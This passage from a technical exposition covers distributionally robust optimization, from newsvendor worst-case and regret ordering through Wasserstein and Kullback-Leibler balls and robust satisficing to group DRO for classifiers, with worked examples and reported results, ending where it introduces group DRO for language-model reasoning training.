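The seller in the second row accepts a guaranteed expected profit of 19.1 instead of 20, which cuts the largest regret from 11 to 0.9. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) explains that the worst-case choice is determined by settings with little to gain, whereas the regret choice is determined by those with much to lose. Here the MEU order depends only on p = 0.3, where no order has an expected profit above 20.

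Herbert Scarf introduced worst-case ordering in 1958 for a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. With a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, a seller following Scarf's rule would order 16.8 units here and be guaranteed an expected profit of 22.9. Fifty years after Scarf, Perakis and Roels proposed minimax regret because they considered worst-case profit too conservative, according to *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012). *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) constructs pricing rules that do reasonably well on worst-case revenue, regret and guaranteed share at once. These rules differ only slightly from those optimal for a single criterion but do much better on the others.

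The MEU order also changes abruptly. The next table keeps the upper end of the range at 0.7 and varies the lower end. Regret is again relative to the best order for the true p.

| Lower end of the range | MEU order | Its largest regret | Minimax-regret order | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 11 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 11 | 17.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 11 | 19.2 | 0.9 |
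| 0.33 | 10 | 11 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.34 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When the lower end passes 1/3, the MEU order doubles from 10 to 20. The guaranteed expected profit hardly changes: at a lower end of 0.33, it is 20 for an order of 10 and 19.9 for an order of 20. But expected profit at p = 0.7 rises from 20 to 31. If the lower end is estimated from data, a few more observations can change the MEU order.

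Ordering 10 also limits what the seller can learn, because the stock sells out at both levels of demand. Unless the seller counts the customers who leave empty-handed, the sales records look the same whatever p is, and the range never narrows. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) studies sellers who see only their sales. It measures regret against the best order for each demand distribution that fits the records. When the records don't determine which order is best, it chooses the order at which the worst regret from ordering too little equals the worst regret from ordering too much. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) adds that if managers stocked up on days when they expected many customers, and the records omit what they knew, the records may not be enough to determine even the frequencies of demand levels that the stock did cover.

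### Balls around the data

Let ℓ(x, z) be the loss from decision x if the uncertain outcome is z. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) then chooses x to minimize

max over Q in C of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)].

For the seller, z is demand and the loss is minus the profit. Most applications define C as a *ball*, which contains all distributions within some radius of a central one. The centre is usually the *empirical distribution* P̂, which gives each of the n past observations a probability of 1/n.

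The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If demand can only be 10 or 20 and was 20 in half of the past seasons, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a probability of 0.2 from a demand of 20 to a demand of 10, so the distance is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A *Kullback-Leibler ball* contains every Q whose divergence D(Q, P̂) is at most the radius. In this example, the range of p from 0.3 to 0.7 is both a Wasserstein ball of radius 2 and a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.082.

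The two balls differ once other levels of demand are possible. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, describe a Kullback-Leibler ball as reweighting the existing data, while a Wasserstein ball also allows the outcomes themselves to change. If a seller has seen only demands of 10 and 20, no distribution in the Kullback-Leibler ball gives a demand of 9 any probability, however large the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the data therefore never contains it. Centring the ball on a fitted model, as Watson and Holmes do, can avoid this.

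A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one comes down to a search over a single number. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, give the formula for a continuous loss and a ball of radius r around P:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of {γr + E_P[max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − γ|z′ − z|)]}.

The number γ is a penalty per unit of distance for moving an outcome from z to z′. The left side cannot exceed the right because the loss after a move, ℓ(z′), is the sum of ℓ(z′) − γ|z′ − z| and the penalty γ|z′ − z|. The average of the first term is at most the expectation in the formula, and the average penalty is at most γr because the average distance is at most r. The harder half of the theorem is that some γ makes the two sides equal.

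Suppose the seller orders 20 units after seeing demands of 10 and 20 equally often, with r = 2, and future demand can take any value from 0 upwards. The loss is 20 − 3z for demands z up to 20. If γ is below 3, moving every demand to 0 adds more to the loss than the penalty of γ per unit moved, and the expression in braces equals 20 − 13γ. If γ is 3 or more, no move adds more than its penalty, and the expression equals 2γ − 25. The minimum is −19, at γ = 3, so the lowest expected profit is 19, which is 6 below the expected profit of 25 at the centre of the ball.

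The 6 is the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst case adds at most this product, and exactly this product under certain conditions. For the seller, every order from 10 to 20 loses the same 6, because the loss has a slope of 3 wherever demand falls short of the stock. The seller therefore orders 20, just as it would without protection. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that the same happens in newsvendor problems generally if the ball is unrestricted. A Wasserstein ball changes the decision only if it raises the worst-case loss of some decisions more than others. It does so in linear regression, where larger coefficients make the loss steeper, so protection amounts to a penalty on large coefficients.

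### What the radius is for

A radius can allow for both sampling error in the source data and a difference between the source and target distributions. More source data reduce only the sampling error.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius to cover sampling error. If each observation consists of m numbers, such as the demands for m products, and extreme values are rare enough, they set

r = (ln(c₁/β)/(c₂n))^(1/max(m, 2))

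for large n, where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on how rare extreme values are. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula.) The ball then contains the source distribution, and the guarantee holds for it, with probability at least 1 − β. As n grows, the radius goes to zero. If β also shrinks at a suitable rate and the loss satisfies some continuity and growth conditions, the decisions converge to the ordinary optimum for the source.

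With m products, where m is more than two, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/m). Halving it takes four times as much data for a seller of one product, and 2^10, or 1,024, times as much for a seller of ten. Later researchers found that the ball need not contain the source distribution. Li and colleagues describe three ways to avoid this slow rate. For linear and similar models, a radius of order n^(−1/2) is enough for a finite-sample guarantee. In the second approach, the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same optimal decision as the source. The third uses a measure of how varied the losses of the available decisions are to get bounds whose rate does not depend on the dimension.

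Even where the formula applies, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider its radius too large in practice. They recommend *cross-validation* or a similar method, which tries several radii and keeps the one that performs best on data held back for testing. This is sensible for dealing with sampling error, but the held-back data also come from the source distribution, so they give no information about how far the target distribution may be from it.

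The radius must stay large to protect against shift, however much data the seller has. If half of a seller's past seasons had high demand and p falls to 0.1 in a new market, the ball needs a radius of at least 4 to contain the new distribution, whether the seller has records of 100 seasons or 10,000. Because Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, the seller can cover both sampling error and shift by adding a radius that shrinks with more data to a fixed radius for the shift. Kullback-Leibler divergences cannot be added in this way.

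Liu and colleagues' bound for regression divides in the same way. For any target within distance δ of the source, a predictor's excess loss relative to the best smooth predictor for that target is at most its excess worst-case loss plus 4δ times the slope of the loss. More data reduce the first term but not the second. The first term can also fall slowly. For the neural networks they study, its rate is n^(−α/(2d + 3α)) up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of input variables and α is the smoothness of the true regression function. With α = 1 and d = 10, this is n^(−1/23).

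*Distributionally Robust Optimization is a Multi-Objective Problem* (2025) treats the radius as a way to balance two goals, low expected cost under the central distribution and low sensitivity to errors in that distribution. Varying the radius gives a nearly optimal set of compromises. In the seller's problem, with demand limited to 10 or 20 and p = 0.5 at the centre, each extra unit of stock adds 0.5 to expected profit at the centre and 0.3 to the profit lost per unit of Wasserstein distance. Both effects are proportional to the extra stock, so a seller using DRO never orders an intermediate amount. The seller orders 20 if the radius is below 5/3 and 10 if it is above.

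### Loss under the shifted distribution

Li and colleagues bound the *excess loss in the target*, the regret against the best decision for the target distribution, which the MEU guarantee does not bound. They compare DRO with two other methods, including the ordinary one, which minimizes average loss on the data.

The other method, *robust satisficing*, needs no radius. The user sets the expected loss they will accept at the centre, which is the lowest achievable loss there plus a tolerance ε. The method then finds a decision and the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q, the decision's expected loss is at most the accepted level plus k times the distance of Q from the centre.

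Let d be the Wasserstein distance from source to target, L a limit on how steeply the loss can change with the outcome, and G the lowest achievable expected loss in the source minus the lowest in the target. Li and colleagues give the following bounds, up to a sampling error of order n^(−1/2).

| Method | Bound on the excess loss in the target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ld + G |
| DRO with radius r | L × (distance from the target to the ball) + Λ + G |
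| Robust satisficing with tolerance ε | kd + ε + G |

Here Λ is how much the worst case over the ball raises the loss of the decision that is best for the source. A larger radius brings the ball closer to the target but increases Λ, so the bound reflects a trade-off between coverage and conservatism. Earlier bounds only got worse as the radius grew, so they gave no reason to choose a large one. Robust satisficing has a similar trade-off, because a larger ε lowers k, which never exceeds L.

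The bound for DRO can be derived as follows, ignoring sampling error. The DRO decision's expected loss in the target is at most its expected loss under the nearest distribution in the ball, plus L times the remaining distance to the target. Its loss under that nearest distribution is at most its worst-case loss over the ball. Because DRO minimizes worst-case loss, its worst case is no higher than that of the source's best decision, which equals the lowest achievable source loss plus Λ. Subtracting the lowest achievable target loss from the resulting limit on the DRO decision's target loss gives the bound.

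The seller's problem shows how informative the bounds are. Demand is again 10 or 20, and the seller knows that p is exactly 0.5 in the source distribution. The seller orders 20 under the ordinary method, 10 under DRO with radius 2, and 18 under robust satisficing with a tolerance of 1.

| Method | Excess loss if p falls to 0.3 | Bound | Excess loss if p rises to 0.7 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
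| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| DRO, radius 2 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Robust satisficing, tolerance 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.8 |

The bounds are close to the truth when the shift hurts the seller, but they are nearly useless for comparing methods when demand improves. DRO and the ordinary method also have the same bound in both cases. For a target outside or on the edge of the ball, the DRO bound is tighter than the ordinary one only if Λ is less than Lr, meaning that the source's best decision is less exposed to shifts than the steepest loss would allow, and an order of 20 is as exposed as any order can be. In Li and colleagues' illustration, where the loss is |1 − xz| and the source always gives z = 1, DRO with any radius below 1 even makes the same decision as the ordinary method. The bounds therefore show what each method gives up, but they do not prove that a robust method will do better.

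### Shifts of unknown size and direction

Li and colleagues compare the methods only in cases where the user knows something about the shift. They note, citing earlier work by Sutter and others, that reliable learning is generally impossible without such knowledge.

More records from the source cannot guarantee the seller a near-best order if the target's p could be anything from 0 to 1. The records look the same whatever the target is, so any method for turning them into orders will produce the same order x for every target p. That order earns x − 10 less than the best one if p is 0 in the target, and 2(20 − x) less if p is 1. Whatever x is, at least one of these shortfalls is 6.67 or more. The regulator who had studied one population and had to decide for another faced the same difficulty because of partial identification.

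An order of 10 still guarantees a profit of 20 whatever p is, but only because demand is known to be at least 10. If demand could fall to zero, the best guarantee would be a profit of 0, from ordering nothing. Chen, Berrett and colleagues point out that when losses are unlimited and an arbitrary distribution may replace even a small fraction ε of the original one, the worst expected loss can be infinite for every decision. They use the data to find a region that contains most of the probability, allow arbitrary changes only inside it, and bound the contribution of the rest separately.

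A decision maker may know only the size of the shift or only its direction. If the size is known, DRO can use it directly as the radius. To give robust satisficing the same information, Li and colleagues set its accepted loss to the worst loss of the ordinary decision over that ball. The two methods then give up about the same amount of performance for robustness. But the target distribution lies inside the DRO ball, while the bound for robust satisficing still includes the term kd, so DRO has the better bound, apart from sampling error.

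If the direction of the shift is known but not its size, the user must guess it. DRO uses the distance to the guessed target as its radius, and robust satisficing uses the ordinary decision's loss under the guessed target as its accepted level. Robust satisficing then gives up less for robustness, because DRO also protects against shifts of that size in every other direction. The total bound for robust satisficing is lower if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true distance. If the guess is correct or too high, the theory does not determine which bound is lower.

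The direction of a shift in demand can matter more to a seller than its size. If p can only rise from 0.5, an order of 20 is best no matter how far p rises.

### Two simulated supply problems

Li and colleagues tested these predictions with a seller of two products. Demand for each product has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. A unit of leftover stock costs 1, a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, and the seller can stock 105 units in total. Only the mean demands shift. The DRO ball contains only normal distributions with the original variances and correlation, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would lead to the same order as the ordinary method.

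When the size of the shift was known and 500 directions were drawn at random, DRO had lower losses overall under the target distribution than robust satisficing at every size. Robust satisficing did worse overall than the ordinary method, and its losses grew quickly as the shift got larger. DRO did better than the ordinary method because it stocked more of the second product, where shortages are expensive. This extra stock could increase losses when demand rose mainly for the first product.

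When the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16 and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. If demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods could beat the ordinary one when the guess was low, and robust satisficing sometimes did better than DRO. DRO did better when the guess was too high. Knowing the direction did not help much when the methods protected the wrong product, as they did when demand rose mainly for the first. In that case, robust satisficing deteriorated rapidly as the guess grew, while DRO was close to the ordinary method for small guesses and worse for large ones.

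The other simulation has ten stores that order stock in advance, then move it between stores or place emergency orders once they see demand. Each store can hold 40 units and has a mean demand of 20 in the source. Advance orders cost 5, 10 or 20 per unit, emergency orders cost 30, and transport costs depend on distance. Mean demand is higher in the target, and the user knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size.

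When the guess was low, the ordinary method ordered too little, and both robust methods generally had lower total costs. Robust satisficing did best when the guess was far too low. The effect of high guesses depended on the price of advance stock. At 5 per unit, DRO quickly ordered so much that emergency and transport costs were close to zero and further stock was wasted, which pushed its total cost well above that of both other methods. At 20 per unit, DRO ordered more cautiously and could beat robust satisficing, whose advance orders kept growing almost in proportion to the guess.

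In both simulations, the shifts came from a family that Li and colleagues had specified in advance, so the results cover wrong guesses about the size of a shift but not shifts outside that family.

### Failure just outside the set

A worst-case decision can also fail when the target differs only slightly from the distributions in the set. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) give the example of a seller who has one item and knows only the median of what buyers would pay for it. If the median is 10, a price of 10 gives the best guarantee, because at least half of the buyers accept it and expected revenue is at least 5. In the worst case, half would pay exactly 10 and the others nothing. If those willing to pay 10 would instead pay only 9.99, nobody buys and the revenue is 0.

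This is consistent with the earlier result that the guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance times the length of the utility scale. Moving half of the buyers from 10 to 9.99 is a change of 1/2 in total variation distance, so the result allows the guarantee to fall from 5 to 5 − 1/2 × 10 = 0. But the change is only 0.005 in Wasserstein distance, and a seller is unlikely to know the median more precisely than that.

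Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee *robust* if it still holds approximately for all distributions close enough to the set, where moving probability a short distance counts as a small change. They prove that every guarantee is robust if the payoff changes continuously with the state. The seller's guarantee is therefore robust, because a change of 0.01 in demand changes profit by at most 0.03. With a bonus of 5 for never turning a customer away, it would no longer be robust. If p were between 0.3 and 0.7, MEU would then order 20 units and guarantee an expected profit of 24. But if high demand turned out to be 20.01 units, the seller would lose the bonus whenever demand was high, and expected profit could be as low as 22.5. Ordering 20.1 units would protect the bonus and cost only 0.1 more.

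Economists usually find a worst-case optimal decision through its least favourable prior. The fragile cases arise when this prior puts all its weight on a few exact values, because the decision is then tailored to those values. For a broad class of selling problems, Ball and Kattwinkel prove that whenever such a prior supports a guarantee above zero, the guarantee is not robust. The seller charges some type of buyer the most that type will pay, so a buyer who values the product slightly less does not buy. Ball and Kattwinkel find similar failures in published results on persuasion, delegation and contracts. The simplicity of many worst-case rules, which researchers often count as a merit, may therefore come from these concentrated priors.

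The remedy is to enlarge the set by adding every distribution within a small Wasserstein distance r of it, and solve the worst-case problem again. The new guarantee is robust and changes continuously with r. Sets defined by a mean and a variance, like Scarf's, usually need no enlargement, and neither do Wasserstein balls. A Kullback-Leibler penalty would not work here, because it can be infinite even when demand only moves from 10 to 9.99.

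Ball and Kattwinkel apply the remedy to a monopolist who knows that a buyer's valuation is between 0.5 and 1. The monopolist minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the revenue lost compared with selling at exactly the buyer's valuation. The original solution draws the price at random and charges exactly 0.5 with probability 0.31. This keeps regret at or below 0.35, but if the valuation is just under 0.5, the buyer never buys and regret jumps to about 0.5. After the enlargement, the monopolist spreads the 0.31 over prices slightly below 0.5. Regret is then a little higher for valuations inside the original range and lower for those just below it. Simply extending the range of valuations downwards would not produce this solution, because the new range would also end abruptly.

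In a 2026 revision, Ball and Kattwinkel state that slightly enlarging any set can make it safe in this sense. Expected payoffs then no longer drop suddenly beyond the enlarged set's boundary. If the original set is convex, the new decision is also optimal under variational preferences with a penalty proportional to the distance from that set. As with robust satisficing, this limits how much the payoff can fall for each unit of distance.

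## Classifiers facing a changed mix of groups

A ball around the data allows for small changes of every kind. Sometimes a designer knows that the same kinds of cases will keep appearing and only their proportions will change. The set of priors can then contain exactly the distributions that change only those proportions.

A *classifier* is a rule that predicts a label from an input, such as the kind of bird from a photograph. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographed birds on new backgrounds to show how ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, can go wrong. Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a standard image network had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent on new pictures, but only 60.0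 per cent on its worst group.

### The worst mix is the worst group

Suppose the training distribution is a mixture of m groups. *Group DRO* takes every mixture of these groups as its set of priors, so it solves

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, L_g(θ) is its expected loss in group g, and q lists the groups' shares. An extreme point of the set attains the maximum, as usual, and here that means putting all the weight on one group. Group DRO therefore minimizes the largest of the m group losses.

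If the distribution of cases within each group stays the same, the classifier's expected loss never exceeds its largest group loss, however much the mix of groups changes.

A formula by Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, shows how much a new mix matters to a fixed classifier:

change in expected loss = d × (highest group loss − lowest group loss) × A.

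Here d is the total variation distance between the old and new shares, and A lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the shift moves cases towards groups with high losses. With two groups whose losses are 0.05 and 0.45, moving 30 per cent of all cases from the first to the second raises the expected loss by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If all the group losses are equal, changing the mix doesn't change the expected loss.

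Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness similarly, as a prediction rate that stays the same under every mix of groups. In their example, a classifier gives a positive prediction to 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, so its overall rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the second group grows from none to all of the population. Stability alone doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance, because a classifier can do equally badly in every group.

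### What the worst group costs on average

Suppose 95 per cent of the training pictures are typical, with each bird on its usual background, and 5 per cent are atypical. The bird's shape indicates the right label in 80 per cent of the pictures, whatever the background.

| What the classifier goes by | Accuracy, typical | Accuracy, atypical | Average at 95:5 | Average at 80:20 | Average at 50:50 |
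|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 0% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Shape | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Either one, by a coin toss | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 80% | 65% |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the background, while group DRO produces one that relies on shape. Group DRO lowers average accuracy under the training mix by 15 points but raises worst-group accuracy from 0 to 80 per cent. Its average accuracy is higher than ordinary training's only if fewer than 80 per cent of future pictures are typical.

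A network has too many possible settings to compare in a table, so the usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It first multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small positive number, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then it adjusts θ slightly to reduce the weighted loss. Groups with high losses gain weight until the classifier improves on them.

Suppose the weights start at 0.95 and 0.05, each error counts as a loss of 1, and η is 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues use. While the classifier goes by the background, each round multiplies the ratio of the atypical pictures' weight to the other group's by about 1.105. After 16 rounds the atypical pictures' weight reaches 21 per cent, and shape becomes the better guide under the weighted mix. Once the classifier goes by shape, both groups have a loss of 0.2 and the weights stop changing. Sagawa and colleagues prove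 that their version of the algorithm converges when the losses are convex, but a neural network's losses are not convex.

### Why a divergence ball can return the ordinary classifier

A designer who doesn't know the groups could train a classifier against the worst distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball, but Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this can be no better than ordinary training. When every error counts equally, the worst distribution in the ball moves as much probability as it can from the cases a classifier gets right to the cases it gets wrong. For a given ball, the resulting error rate depends only on the classifier's error rate in training. The classifier with the lowest training error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, although others may tie with it if the ball is so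 large that the worst case reaches 100 per cent. The result holds for every *f-divergence*, a family of measures that includes Kullback-Leibler.

In the bird example, the ball must have a radius of at least 0.83 to contain the 50:50 mix. At that radius, the background classifier's highest error rate is 50 per cent, which it reaches under the 50:50 mix. The ball also contains a distribution under which a classifier that uses shape is wrong on about 80 per cent of the pictures, so the worst-case rule chooses the background classifier, as ordinary training does. Group DRO avoids this because its set contains only reweightings of whole groups, which leave shape as reliable as before.

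Networks are trained to minimize a *surrogate loss*, which is smoother than the error count and also depends on how confident each prediction is. For common surrogates, Hu and colleagues show that worst-case training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, if the choice of classifiers is unrestricted and that distribution is known. With limited data and an ordinary network, they show that any point where worst-case training settles is also one where ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

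The problem affects regression less, because the same loss usually applies in training and in use. For classification, Hu and colleagues recommend adding assumptions about the structure of the shift.

### Networks that fit every training example

Knowing the groups isn't always enough. Besides the birds, Sagawa and colleagues used 162,770 celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, only 1,387 of which show blond men. They also used pairs of sentences, for which the network must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in these pairs.

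| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | Stopped early | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Faces | Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Faces | Stopped early | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | Standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
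| Sentences | Stopped early | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the networks fitted almost every training example. If the loss is close to zero everywhere, the largest group loss is too, so the same network does well on both the average and the worst-case objectives. Stopping early prevents a perfect fit, and the objective then affects which examples the network gets wrong. Ordinary training leaves high error on the rare groups, which group DRO reduces. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets, but not on the sentences.

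In the standard runs, the optimizer had already brought the worst group's training loss close to zero. The problem was that only 56 training pictures represented all waterbirds on land, so the set built from the training data did not contain that group's true distribution. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest bird group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This adds ten times as much to the loss of a group with a hundredth as many examples.

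### Estimating the groups

Many datasets don't record which group each example belongs to. In a study published in October 2026, Kim and colleagues estimate the groups from the data. They start from TabPFN, a *tabular foundation model*, which takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. It gives each example an attention weight, and a label's probability is the total weight on the examples with that label.

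Their method, DR-TFM, clusters the examples within each label by TabPFN's internal representation of them, then applies group DRO to the clusters. It adjusts only 8,320 parameters, about 0.016 per cent of the model, to change how attention spreads over the examples. In a simulation where minority groups made up 10 per cent of the training data, the adjustment raised the median share of a minority row's attention that went to examples from its own group from 23 to 56 per cent.

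The study uses five datasets, on incomes, bank deposits, credit card defaults, online shopping and taxi rides. Each test pairs a two-valued attribute, such as sex, with the two possible labels to form four groups. "Mean" in the table is the unweighted average of the four group accuracies, so it differs from ordinary accuracy over all test cases. "Worst" is the lowest of the four. Both are averaged over the attributes and datasets.

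| Method | Needs true groups | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of a neural network | No | 72.14% | 44.67% |
| KL-DRO | No | 69.03% | 43.22% |
| Chi-squared DRO | No | 70.00% | 47.82% |
| GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters and then uses group DRO | No | 72.69% | 62.89% |
| TabPFN, unadjusted | No | 73.75% | 47.94% |
| DR-TFM | No | 79.31% | 72.57% |
| Group DRO on a neural network | Yes | 76.48% | 71.79% |
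| DR-TFM with the true groups | Yes | 79.26% | 73.66% |

Chi-squared DRO gained about three points of worst-group accuracy over ordinary training and lost about two points of mean accuracy, while KL-DRO did worse on both measures. Kim and colleagues took these two results from a 2025 article by Tong and colleagues, so small differences from the runs they did themselves carry little weight. KL-DRO was also erratic, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points between runs in worst-group accuracy on the taxi data.

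A cleaner comparison uses the same model, tunes the same parameters and changes only the objective. Tuning TabPFN's 8,320 adjustable parameters to minimize the average loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.34 per cent, while group DRO with the estimated groups gave 72.57 per cent. All four chi-squared balls that Kim and colleagues tried did worse than minimizing the average loss, and the largest ball gave only 37.14 per cent. The chi-squared results fit Hu and colleagues' analysis, since the rows with the highest losses are often just hard to predict and need not belong to a neglected group.

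DR-TFM raises the mean as well as worst-group accuracy, but the mean already assumes a changed mix. Sessions that end in a purchase count for half of the mean, though they make up only about 15 per cent of the online shopping sessions. Any loss of accuracy under the original mix is therefore not visible in these figures. Unequal numbers of the two labels do not seem to explain the whole gain in worst-group accuracy, because fine-tuning TabPFN with equal total weight on each label brought it only to 48.35 per cent.

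### Shifts that the set leaves out

Kim and colleagues also trained on census data from one American state and predicted incomes in another. The next table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training state and test state | TabPFN | DR-TFM, estimated groups | DR-TFM, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Massachusetts | 61.57% | 69.70% | 78.02% |
| Massachusetts, Michigan | 71.86% | 66.43% | 76.36% |
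| Michigan, Arizona | 59.08% | 68.84% | 76.25% |

In the second row, protecting the estimated groups made the classifier worse than protecting none, while protecting the true groups, formed from sex, race and income, made it better. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clusters did not match the groups that mattered in Michigan.

Using more clusters enlarges the set but may not add the right mixes. On the first five datasets, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.57 per cent with two clusters per label to 61.39 per cent with eight. The extra clusters add mixes that match none of the tested attributes, and they leave fewer examples for estimating each loss. On the census data within single states, the number of clusters made little difference.

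Even perfectly chosen groups don't help if something changes inside them. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online retailer that predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data came from customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, though its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20 per cent. The chance that a neural network ranked a randomly chosen lost customer above a randomly chosen returning one then fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

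The promotion attracted different customers and also changed how their behaviour related to the risk of losing them. Before the promotion, large discounts sent by email were associated with a higher risk, and afterwards with a lower one. If such a relationship reverses within every group, no mix of the old groups can reproduce the new relationship.

Duan and colleagues respond with a set that allows both kinds of change. They split the training data into several sources, such as periods or regions, and train a model on each. To find plausible changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, they search for cases that one source's model gets wrong but another's gets right. Two penalties limit how far the search goes, and the designer sets them by leaving out one source at a time and checking performance on it.

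They compare the usual trade-off between coverage and conservatism to paying an insurance premium. Leaving out a source, like cross-validating a ball's radius, tests only for differences already in the data, and this promotion was the first of its kind.

### Sets learned from generative models

A generative model can supply cases that are missing from the training data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Their set contains the distributions that the diffusion model can produce while keeping its training loss on the real data within a limit. The method alternates between adjusting the diffusion model to produce data on which the predictor does badly and updating the predictor on those data.

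Wen and Yang tested it on a renewable energy prediction task, with test data whose distributions differed from the training data by varying amounts.

| Method | Average squared error over the test sets | Highest squared error on any test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Diffusion-based DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

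Here even the standard balls did better than ordinary training, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' distinction between regression and classification.

The budget limits D(P, Q), where P is the training distribution and Q the generated one, whereas the radius of a Kullback-Leibler ball limits D(Q, P). This reversal lets Q include new cases, but the budget constrains them only weakly. If Q draws 90 per cent of its cases from P and the rest from anywhere, D(P, Q) is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. How realistic the new cases are therefore depends on the generator, and the guarantee covers only shifts that the generator can produce.

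### When training misses the worst-case solution

A suitable set is of little use if the optimizer cannot solve the problem that the set defines. Wen and Yang prove only that their method approaches a local optimum. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) lists further obstacles. Most DRO methods take plain gradient steps, while the most successful optimizers for neural networks, such as Adam, adapt the step for each parameter. Many DRO methods also need the exact loss of an entire group, but networks learn from small batches that may contain few or no members of that group.

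Their optimizer, ALSO, combines Adam-like steps with group weights that it updates from batches. It subtracts λD(q, q₀) from the objective, where q₀ is a reference mix, to keep the weights from collapsing onto one group. For given losses, the worst-case weights are proportional to q₀ exp(L_g/λ). Suppose two groups have equal reference weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.6. Group DRO puts all the weight on the second group, whereas ALSO's objective gives it 88 per cent with λ = 0.2 and 60 per cent with λ = 1. As with variational preferences, the guarantee weakens by λD(q, q₀) if the target mix is q.

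Feoktistov and colleagues prove that ALSO converges for non-convex losses. They report that it outperforms ordinary optimizers and earlier DRO methods on several tasks, including learning from unbalanced and tabular data.

Kim and colleagues' experiments show that the training procedure can matter a lot even when the set of priors stays the same. Adjusting all of TabPFN's parameters can produce every classifier that adjusting 8,320 of them can. Yet when group DRO adjusted all of them, its worst-group accuracy was lower (68.98 per cent, compared with 72.57 per cent) and its results varied more between runs. Either the optimizer missed the better solution or the model overfit because more parameters were adjusted.

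### Training language models to reason

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) applies group DRO to language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. In the baseline, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the model writes four answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above that problem's average more probable. GRPO treats all problems alike, so the model may spend much of its training on problems it can already solve.

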